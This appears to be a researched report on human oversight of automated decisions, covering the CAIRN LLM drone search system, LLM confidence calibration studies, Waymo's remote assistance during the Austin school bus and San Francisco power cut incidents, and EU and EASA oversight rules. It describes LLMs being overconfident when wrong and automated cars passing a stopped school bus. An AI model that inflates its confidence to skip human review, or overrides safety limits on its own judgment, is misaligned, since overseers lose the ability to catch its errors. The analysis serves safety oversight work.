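| Judge the clue | Highly relevant, because it matches the girl's clothing |
| Work out what it implies | The search should move to the lake and its shore |
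| Plan | Search the shore first, then the water |
| Check safety, ethics and regulations | The flight would enter prohibited airspace |
| Decide whether to ask a person | Ask the operator to approve that flight |

At each step, the system gives the model advice from a collection of 73 entries the researchers compiled from search and rescue literature. Three more language-model agents check the plan, one each for safety, ethics and regulations. If a drone had to cross protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, the regulatory agent might reject the plan while the ethical agent approved it despite the violation because lives were at stake. If the agents can't agree, the operator decides.

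The software then shows the operator a question with the images, location, reasons and estimated cost, and delays the action until the operator answers. Each of the five language model steps took 30 to 45 seconds, or about two and a half to four minutes in total, so an operator who answers in half a minute adds little to the delay.

### How the confidence values combine

CAIRN turns ratings of high, medium and low into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. With the weights the researchers chose, the strength of a clue is

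*strength* = 0.5 × *relevance* + 0.25 × *confidence in the object* + 0.25 × *confidence in the interpretation*

All three ratings for the hat are high, so its strength is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The software multiplies the probability of the waterways strategy by 1 + 0.8, then rescales all five probabilities so they add up to one.

Suppose the region search started at 65 per cent and waterways at 12 per cent, figures the paper uses in another example. The hat would raise waterways to about 20 per cent and lower the region to about 59 per cent. Waterways would overtake the region only after three clues this strong. In the simulated mission, too, the hat wasn't enough for the software to change the strategy automatically, so it alerted the operator, who confirmed the switch. A drone soon found the girl beside the lake.

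Because the formula is a weighted average, confidence can make up for a lack of relevance. A hat with low relevance would still score 0.45 if the other two ratings were high. The language model supplies both the relevance rating and the confidence in the interpretation, so one misunderstanding could inflate three-quarters of the score.

### When the software may act alone

If one strategy is clearly the most likely, a drone may act within it or switch to it without asking, but needs the operator's approval to switch to any other. If several strategies are about equally likely, the drone may switch among them and need only notify the operator. In the paper's example, four strategies have probabilities of 21 to 23 per cent and the fifth has 12 per cent, so only a switch to the fifth needs approval.

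The software therefore asks fewer questions about strategy when it is less certain which strategy is best. This makes sense if the strategies really are equally promising, because choosing the wrong one loses little. But the probabilities may also be close because the software has too little information, which is when an operator with local knowledge could help most.

Whether a detour needs approval also depends on how long it would take. In the simulation, the software sent a drone on a ten-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, which turned out to be irrelevant. A longer detour would go into a queue for a person or the system's central planner to approve. Fixed limits on altitude, range and battery reserve apply whatever the language model recommends.

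The researchers set many of these values by hand. They report that the system behaved as expected, but they give no error rate. The lake search illustrates how the system asks an operator for approval, but it doesn't show how often an operator would catch a bad plan.

### Why the model's confidence is a weak trigger

Cleland-Huang and colleagues showed the model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and said that the missing cyclist had been riding a red one. The model gave contradictory answers, one ruling the bicycle out and another treating it as relevant despite the difference in colour. A "high" rating on the wrong answer would have made the mistake more likely to go ahead.

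A trigger based on confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose ten of 100 plans are bad and the software sends the operator the 20 plans with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, those 20 will include about two bad plans, the same as a random sample of 20.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, how likely their answers were to be right. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, but they were right 79 per cent of the time. The gap varied with difficulty. When the models predicted a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34 per cent, but they were right less than 10 per cent of the time. When the margin was 20 years, they were underconfident. Raising the confidence threshold by a fixed amount would therefore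 fail on the hardest cases, which most need a person.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, report that language models tend to express too much confidence when their facts are wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. It also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. This is a reason not to let a model grade its own reading of a clue.

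In the study by Michael and colleagues, confidence tracked the true chance of being right far more closely among models designed to reason at length, a group that doesn't include GPT-4o. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and scored how well their stated confidence matched the results. The best two did about as well as a human volunteer, but five did worse than guessing at random and claiming a 25 per cent chance each time. The worst was one of its maker's more recent models, so a search team would have to test the exact model it planned to use, and test again after an update.

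*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a method that calibrates a robot's confidence against past cases to decide which actions remain plausible. The robot proceeds if only one action is left and asks for help if there are several. KnowNo's statistical guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, which is less likely when each action changes what the robot faces next. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that if the underlying scores are poor, the list of plausible actions grows and the robot asks too often.

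### Checks outside the language model

Several of CAIRN's developers later proposed checking the language model's plans against separate evidence. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) defines a *cognition envelope* as an external check that determines whether the software may carry out a decision. It addresses errors that fixed limits on altitude and battery do not catch, such as a safe flight that wastes an hour on the wrong side of a river.

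Their version has two checks. A cost check limits the time and battery power that a plan may use. The other check is a map showing how likely the missing person is to be in each small area:

*likelihood* = *reachability* × *attraction*

Reachability depends on how far the person could have walked since the last sighting, given the slopes, water and type of ground. Attraction reflects how strongly that type of person tends to follow features such as trails and shorelines. The software ranks the possible search areas by likelihood, then compares the proposed area's rank and score with those of the best area.

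| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Accept | Both the rank and the score relative to the best area are high enough |
| Alert, for the operator to review | The plan isn't accepted, but at least one of them passes a lower threshold |
| Reject | Neither passes the lower threshold |

Suppose the proposed area ranks in the top tenth but is only 40 per cent as likely as the best area. If acceptance requires at least 50 per cent and an alert requires 20, the operator has to review the plan.

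All the thresholds loosen when the map is less certain. The researchers intend this to involve the operator more, but it also makes plans easier to accept without review, so the net effect on the operator's involvement depends on the settings.

If the software asks for help, the drone continues its current task while it waits. If nobody answers, it keeps following the old plan, though the delay could harm the lost person.

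### What the tests found

The researchers built ten search scenarios in five regions, half based on news reports of real searches and half hypothetical. They varied the clue, the weather, the drones and the time since the last sighting to produce 350 tests, although the results section gives the total as 360.

The language model correctly judged the relevance of 57 of 60 clues. It rejected all ten irrelevant clues but also wrongly rejected three of the 50 relevant ones. According to the paper, these errors occurred because a bird blocked the camera's view and because the model missed the significance of campfire smoke. Ten irrelevant clues are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, since a model that accepted a quarter of such clues would still reject all ten about one time in 18.

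The map check then gave these results for the search plans:

| Location of the clue | Accept | Alert | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be inside the current search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| More remote | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The check was clearly stricter about remote places, but the paper doesn't report how many accepted plans were bad or how many rejected plans were good. A plan to search a remote place can be a good one. If the missing person's glove really is five kilometres away, searching near it may be the best option.

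These figures come from a map that ignored the new clue. When the researchers updated the map to include it, the check accepted more plans in both groups. Updating the map fixes the problem with the glove but makes the check less independent, because the map changes only if the language model has rated the clue at least moderately relevant. If the model mistakes a stranger's glove for the missing person's, the error can both produce the plan and make the map favour it. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn about such overlap in the evidence and suggest asking a person when the evidence behind the check is unreliable.

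### When the drone's explanation is wrong

Escalating a case to an operator helps only if the operator can spot the mistake. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed recorded missions to 78 online workers without drone expertise and seven people with drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers. Each mission lasted about 90 seconds, and the drones displayed explanations of their actions.

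In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. The online workers correctly answered 23 per cent of the questions about the situation, compared with 62.5 per cent for a video in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced people also believed the drone had found a person.

Most of the workers were paying attention to the drone. Of those who watched the false sighting, 87.5 per cent understood what the drone was doing, and 81 per cent looked at its camera feed or wanted to. Several said that objects in the feed were hard to recognize, so a clearer picture might have helped them more than a reminder to check.

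More detailed explanations didn't seem to help workers when two drones reported events at once. Of the workers who saw brief explanations, 64 per cent understood both events, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw detailed ones, though the two groups watched different videos. The system left out the details when a drone's confidence was high, which reduced clutter but could remove useful evidence when the drone was wrong.

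The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse. The study can't establish that, because every video included explanations and the videos differed in other ways. We can also learn little from the online workers about trained search operators, who would know the equipment and could take control or ask for another view. The experienced group is more relevant, but it had only seven people, so the share of experienced people who would accept the false sighting could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 96 per cent.

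### Choosing what should trigger a question

A trigger for human review can also depend on the kind of action, regardless of the model's confidence. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the operator must preview and confirm every drone movement the language model requests. CAIRN's rule about leaving the leading strategy is narrower because it lets routine moves proceed without confirmation.

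Three invented mistakes show how the triggers differ:

| Mistake | Low confidence | Outside map | Leaving the leading strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat belongs to another child, but the model is sure it is the girl's and moves the search to the lake | No question | Probably no question, because she could have reached the lake | Question |
| The model confidently sends a drone across a river the girl couldn't cross, as part of the same strategy | No question | Alert or reject | No question |
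| The model is unsure about a blurred object nearby but treats it as a clue within the same strategy | Question | Probably no question | No question |

Even when the software asks about the hat, the operator sees a picture that matches the girl's description and may well approve the plan. It would be better to send the picture to her parents instead, who might know at once that the hat isn't hers. A good question would therefore include the picture and a quick way to reach them.

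Asking the operator about every movement would cover all three mistakes but could produce too many questions. If seven drones each changed task every ten minutes, the operator would get 42 requests an hour and might stop reading them. Merritt and colleagues also warn that strong alerts can draw an operator's attention away from the wider situation.

A search team should probably require approval for large changes, such as moving several drones to the lake, and use the map to check smaller ones. Low confidence could trigger an extra question, but high confidence should never cancel a question that another trigger requires. No study described here compares the three triggers on the same plans. Researchers could start that comparison with the 350 search tests if experienced rescuers first marked which plans they would refuse.

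## Waymo's remote assistants, the school bus and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis send questions to people every day while operating on public roads. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. That winter, a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped car in Austin, Texas, that it was not facing a school bus with its signals on. In San Francisco the same winter, a power cut led so many cars to ask for help at once that some stopped at junctions to wait for an answer.

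### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. According to Waymo's reply to Markey (2026), a car sends a request when its software encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. The request goes to an available assistant with the right training. Some requests are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

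The assistant sees live and recorded pictures from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, which cites a Waymo blog post. After answering, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

The car keeps driving itself while a remote assistant advises it, and its software may use the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it. Waymo says its software settles the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

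Assistants don't watch the cars between requests. They avoid long passive monitoring, which people do badly, but they can help only with problems the software recognizes. If the software misreads a situation and doesn't flag it, no assistant will see the error in time.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly one for every 43 cars. The ratio is only a guide, because some cars are parked or charging and some of the 70 belong to the team that handles collisions. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

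Working time gives a better idea of the assistants' capacity. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of work a week, and Waymo's cars drive about four million miles in that time. The assistants can give each mile at most 10.6 seconds of attention on average. If each answer took ten seconds, they could handle about one request per mile, provided the requests arrived evenly. Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret, though it says the rate per mile has fallen. The other six companies also refused to give Markey their figures.

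The median one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so a question and its answer spend about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. The assistant also has to look at the pictures and respond, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's staff, treats the longer delay from the Philippines as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving, where a person steers the vehicle from a distance, dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A car that is stationary while it waits can tolerate a much longer delay than one that needs steering.

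### A stopped car and a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the Austin event in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

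A Waymo car with nobody inside came from the opposite direction. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. The Waymo car was the first to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The stopped Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed on the Waymo car's side of the road, the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

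NTSB has not determined the cause. Its preliminary report does not state what the assistant saw, how long the assistant took to answer, or how the software had classified the bus. The assistant may have misread a clear picture or received a poor one. Other cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive, but NTSB does not report whether the assistant saw them.

### One answer released the car

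The published facts do not show automation bias, because NTSB does not report that the assistant received a suggested answer from the car. If anything, the wording of the question pointed towards the bus's signals possibly being on, and the assistant answered that they were off.

Automation bias is a more obvious risk at May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company. The company told Markey in a letter that its assistants can approve driving choices the vehicle proposes.

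In Austin, a car had already stopped safely when a remote assistant's answer let it proceed. This was a wrongful override, because a person overturned the software's correct provisional decision.

We can use the placement rule from the first section to estimate how accurate an assistant needs to be in this role. Suppose that passing a loading school bus does 100 times (an invented figure) as much damage as waiting needlessly behind a parked yellow lorry. Suppose also that the assistant's time costs nothing and that they always free a car that has no reason to wait.

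If half of the cars that contact a remote assistant have stopped for a real school bus with its signals on, contacting the assistant does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 100 of those correctly stopped cars are wrongly released. If the share is nine in ten, the limit is one in 900. As the software gets better at stopping only when it should, the assistants also have to become more accurate, or contacting them will do more harm than good.

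Waymo measures how correctly and quickly its assistants handle requests. It retrains them every six months and withdraws their certification as soon as they make a mistake. It has not published how often they answer wrongly, so outsiders can't tell whether they would meet limits like these. Measuring speed could encourage assistants to answer before they are sure, depending on how much weight supervisors give it.

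A wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "no" could have put a child in danger. Waymo could therefore require more evidence before a "no" takes effect. A second assistant might have to confirm it, or the car might stay still until its own cameras showed the stop arms folded away. Either check would take time, but a car that has stopped for a bus can usually wait.

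Asking the assistant a simpler question might also help. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "no" doesn't show whether the assistant doubted the kind of vehicle or the state of its lights. "Are the stop arms out?" is easier to answer from a picture. The assistant should also be able to answer "can't tell", in which case the car would stay where it is.

### Can the car refuse bad advice?

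Waymo told Markey that its software can reject an assistant's suggestion and that the company tests this ability before every release. The other companies gave similar assurances. Markey's staff argue that the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances because the car followed unsafe guidance. Their report comes from one senator's office, not a Senate committee, and relies on the NTSB's preliminary account of the event.

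The car evidently failed to reject a wrong answer, but that doesn't show that Waymo's assurance about unsafe paths is false. The software has strong evidence against a suggested path if the sensors detect a cyclist in it, but much less evidence against a wrong answer about signals it couldn't identify confidently itself. Its ability to reject advice therefore protects people better against collisions that can be predicted from sensor data than against mistakes about what a signal means.

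That limit matters near a school bus, where the law makes drivers wait even when the path is clear, because a child may run into the road at the last moment.

Markey's staff also ask whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated pictures. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's assistants with Philippine licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The car's question was also about what was visible, not the details of Texas law. The bus was displaying its signals when the car stopped and still had its arms out when the car passed, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed the picture. An old recording or a broken connection might have.

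### How many bus incidents involved an assistant?

By early December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars passing school buses since the start of the school year, and had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when pupils usually travel. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so. A Waymo car was still driving through Austin at 7:55 on a school morning in January.

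On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In the cases described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off while the bus's signals were still on. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, so a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The quoted explanation does not mention a remote assistant.

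Some of the incidents apparently came from the software's own reasoning. The NTSB mentions an assistant only in its account of the 12 January incident, and does not say whether one took part in a similar incident involving a special-needs bus two days later. None of these documents says how many incidents involved an assistant. Waymo should be able to supply that number, since it says it logs every exchange between an assistant and a car.

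In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the new software in November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

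NHTSA intends to find out what caused the incidents after the update. If the assistants' answers caused some of them, changing how the software judges that the car is in the way would not have prevented those incidents. Waymo would then need to change the question it asks assistants, the pictures it shows them, or what the car is allowed to do after a "no".

### The evening the traffic lights went out

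On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo adopted this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its blog post about the power cut.

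Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission give the fullest account of the evening. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), combines records from the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Lights begin to fail, but Waymo sees no notable trouble at them in the first hours |
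| About 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| After 5:14 p.m. | A Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
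| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's own account shows that requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them. It describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, a backlog and longer response times, and says some cars stood at dark traffic lights while they waited. Staying stopped until an assistant answered would have kept the car in Austin safe, but at a busy junction it blocked traffic.

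The account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of assistants on duty that evening or the longest wait. It is therefore unclear how short of assistants Waymo was, or whether assigning requests better would have been enough. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not look like a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025).

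Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly give the number of stops as the number of stopped cars.

Some of the stops happened away from dark lights, because of traffic jams or other drivers. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at one of them, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. A small share of failures can still do a lot of harm when cars are stopped in busy junctions.

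The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One car delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The city warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Some incidents are probably also missing from the records, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

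### When the emergency line was also busy

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special phone line 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing on 2 March, Waymo said a surge in requests from its cars had delayed its responses to both the cars and the dispatchers, according to SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority.

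In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same line without getting an effective response. From July 2026, California law requires that emergency workers be able to reach a person at a driverless car company within 30 seconds, KQED reports.

At the hearing, a city supervisor questioned whether people in the Philippines could judge conditions in San Francisco. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location made no difference that evening. The published delays support him on connection speed, since sending a question to the Philippines and getting an answer back takes only about 0.2 seconds longer than using a US centre, and each recorded stop lasted at least 120 seconds.

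Officials had trouble getting the figures they needed to judge Waymo's staffing. On 9 January the company refused to tell the commission how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. At the March hearing it would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or give its ratio of assistants to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published figures from which a rough ratio could be calculated. Unlike the officials who met Cruise after its crash, these officials knew what information was missing. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the power cut showed that companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated.

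### How a sensible trigger creates a queue

A company can have plenty of remote assistants on most days and far too few during a power cut. For example, in a hypothetical city with 800 driverless cars, ten assistants who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can together answer 20 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving, so an average of eight requests arrive each minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in only about one minute in 10,000, or roughly once a week. A manager might reasonably decide from these records that ten assistants are more than enough.

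Then the traffic lights fail, and each car meets a dark light every five minutes. It sends a request at one in five of them, or once in 25 minutes of driving. The 800 cars now send 32 requests a minute, 12 more than the assistants can answer. Cars that are already waiting don't send new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as it gets longer.

| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
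|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 210 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 273 | 14 minutes |
| Eventually | 300 | 15 minutes |

The queue stops growing when the cars still driving send only as many requests as the assistants can answer:

*cars waiting* = 800 − (20 answers per minute × 25 minutes between requests) = 300

The assistants in this example make no mistakes, and it is reasonable for any one car to ask about a dark traffic light. A half-minute pause is worth it to avoid a collision. But each request delays every car behind it in the queue, so the burden of a review in the placement rule grows as more cars ask. A company that calculates this burden from an ordinary day will set a trigger that makes cars ask too often in an emergency.

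Small changes in load can greatly lengthen or shorten the queue. If the software requested help at one dark light in ten, the cars would send 16 requests a minute and the long queue would not form. Taking half of the cars off the road or doubling the number of assistants would also prevent it. These measures work best early, because a company that waits until 200 cars are stuck also has to clear the backlog.

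Stalled cars can block each other, so an assistant may clear a car to proceed when it still can't move. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could make delays compound. He says he is speculating about Waymo, though he has seen the problem elsewhere in the industry. In a jam, assistants should first answer the car at the front, or the one blocking an ambulance, even if other cars asked earlier.

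### Fewer questions and a safer way to wait

Waymo has since added an alert that tells staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having no power, so cars there need to ask less often. At the March hearing, the company said it had set up a system for prioritizing problems and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not say how many people it had added.

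Marking an area as having a power cut replaces many small decisions with a single large one, like setting a height ceiling for drones near an airport. It should shorten the queue for remote assistants, but a mistake would affect every car in the area. For example, if the traffic lights came back on while the area was still marked, cars would have to give what their cameras saw priority over the mark. A person should check the area's boundaries and remove the mark when the power returns.

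Other companies described different safeguards in their letters to Markey. Zoox, which runs driverless taxis, monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available cars, add assistants or move requests to another centre. Aurora (2026), a driverless lorry company, says its vehicle is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. Neither letter includes results from a real emergency on the scale of the San Francisco power cut.

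At a dark traffic light, a car that gets no answer within a short time could pull out of the lane if it has room. If there is no room, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop, which Waymo's software can already do. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but an assistant had confirmed an unknown number of them. Waymo would need to check how the cars did without help before making the four-way stop the default. At a school bus, a car that gets no answer should stay where it is.

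In June 2026 Waymo began updating its cars after a separate recall over motorway construction zones. According to NHTSA, the remedy includes more remote assistance if a car enters one. Several cars could reach the same closed lane within a few minutes and each request assistance. Sending one assistant's answer to all of them would save time, but a wrong "go ahead" would let them all proceed.

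## European rules on human oversight of AI in vehicles and aircraft

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of some AI systems to deal with automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU rule that mentions a cognitive bias. But Article 14 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars or drones, which have their own safety laws. The European Commission only has to take Article 14 into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws.

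### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components used to manage road traffic, so the article could apply to software that sets a city's traffic signals. Control room staff must be able to oversee the software effectively while it runs, which means they can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject its suggestions and stop it.

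The design must also enable operators "to remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't specify how, so a company might use anything from a warning in the manual to a screen that hides the machine's suggestion until the operator has looked at the cameras.

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which supplies a system under its own name after developing it or having it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full definitions. In the traffic example, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

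| | Provider (software company) | Deployer (city) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| Does the duty mention automation bias? | Yes | No |
| What it controls | The screen, the information on it and the instructions | Workload, staffing, training and who answers for mistakes |

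These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as traffic management and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

### Why cars and drones are treated differently

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. Lifts and medical devices are in Section A, and their makers will have to comply with Article 14. Cars and drones are in Section B. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. The 2026 amendments changed that list but did not add Article 14.

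If a drone's collision-avoidance display led supervisors to trust it too much, the manufacturer would not breach Article 14, even after August 2028. It would break the law only if aviation rules contained a similar duty.

When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under the vehicle and aviation laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. These provisions have applied since the amendments entered into force, on 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The amendments also added this requirement to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law.

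Taking a requirement into account is a weaker obligation than applying it. The European Parliament and Council say the Commission should consider the technical features of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing approval and enforcement arrangements. They were stricter about machinery, which they moved to Section B. The Commission must write machinery rules that reflect the Act's requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments set no such deadline for aircraft or cars.

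Article 14, on human oversight, may matter sooner in trials, because a new Article 60a lets EU countries allow real-world tests of whether AI in Section B products meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The company must first agree a test plan with the authority. Countries don't have to offer such trials, but one that permitted a drone trial could use it to measure how often supervisors notice a bad manoeuvre.

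### Officials who use AI to read applications

Article 14 would probably not cover a European aviation authority that used a language model to rate drone applications under SORA, the risk assessment method described earlier. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention flight permits. The introduction to the 2026 amendments also gives tools that score applications for public permits or licences as an example of AI that isn't high-risk.

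The authority would still have a duty concerning its staff's *AI literacy*, because that duty applies to all AI systems. Before the 2026 amendments weakened the duty, organisations had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course might be enough, even if officials still accepted nearly every draft afterwards.

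A pilot who was refused permission might get more help from data protection law, which restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a ruling on credit scores in which the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the score had decisively determined the final decision, even if a person formally made it. The two researchers conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

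By the same reasoning, a pilot could argue that an official who always follows the software's rating has not really made a decision. It is uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling from loans to flight permits. Even if it did, the pilot would have reason to challenge a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful approval, which is usually more dangerous.

### What the aviation agency proposes

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is working on rules that would adapt the AI Act's requirements to aviation. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, so companies did not yet have to follow it.

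EASA sorts AI into four levels by how the system and its user share the work. The examples here are illustrations, not EASA's own.

| Level | The person's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | No direct interaction with the AI, which has no link to decisions | Software sorts maintenance records |
| 1: assistance | Uses the AI's information or advice, then decides | Software suggests a route to a controller |
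| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Oversees a system that decides or acts automatically | A search drone changes its route while an operator watches |
| 3: advanced automation | Intervenes little or not at all during the operation | A delivery drone avoids other aircraft with nobody watching |

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. Commission errors are the main risk from automation bias at Level 1, while omission errors matter more at Level 2. In June 2026, EASA published a separate draft guidance paper that explores Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

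The levels describe a person's intended role, which may differ from what the person does. The message in the false engine fire experiment would be Level 1 if an AI had produced it, yet almost every pilot acted on it. A regulator that required less evidence for a Level 1 system because a person made the final decision would have missed this danger.

EASA accepts that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It advises authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. That question would have applied to Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. EASA also warns that people may trust a system too little, a problem that Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention.

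EASA's approach also covers AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the company may not have to *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the job. If the company relies on the output without that check, it must qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

Letting a company skip qualification of a tool because an engineer checks its output makes sense if the check works. But an engineer who reads the tool's answer first and catches a tenth of its errors has not verified it independently, even after signing every page. An authority should therefore ask for evidence of the engineer's catch rate before it grants the exemption. EASA also tells authorities to identify AI in their own processes, and they could measure the catch rate of officials who review AI drafts in the same way.

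### Rules for approving fully automated vehicles

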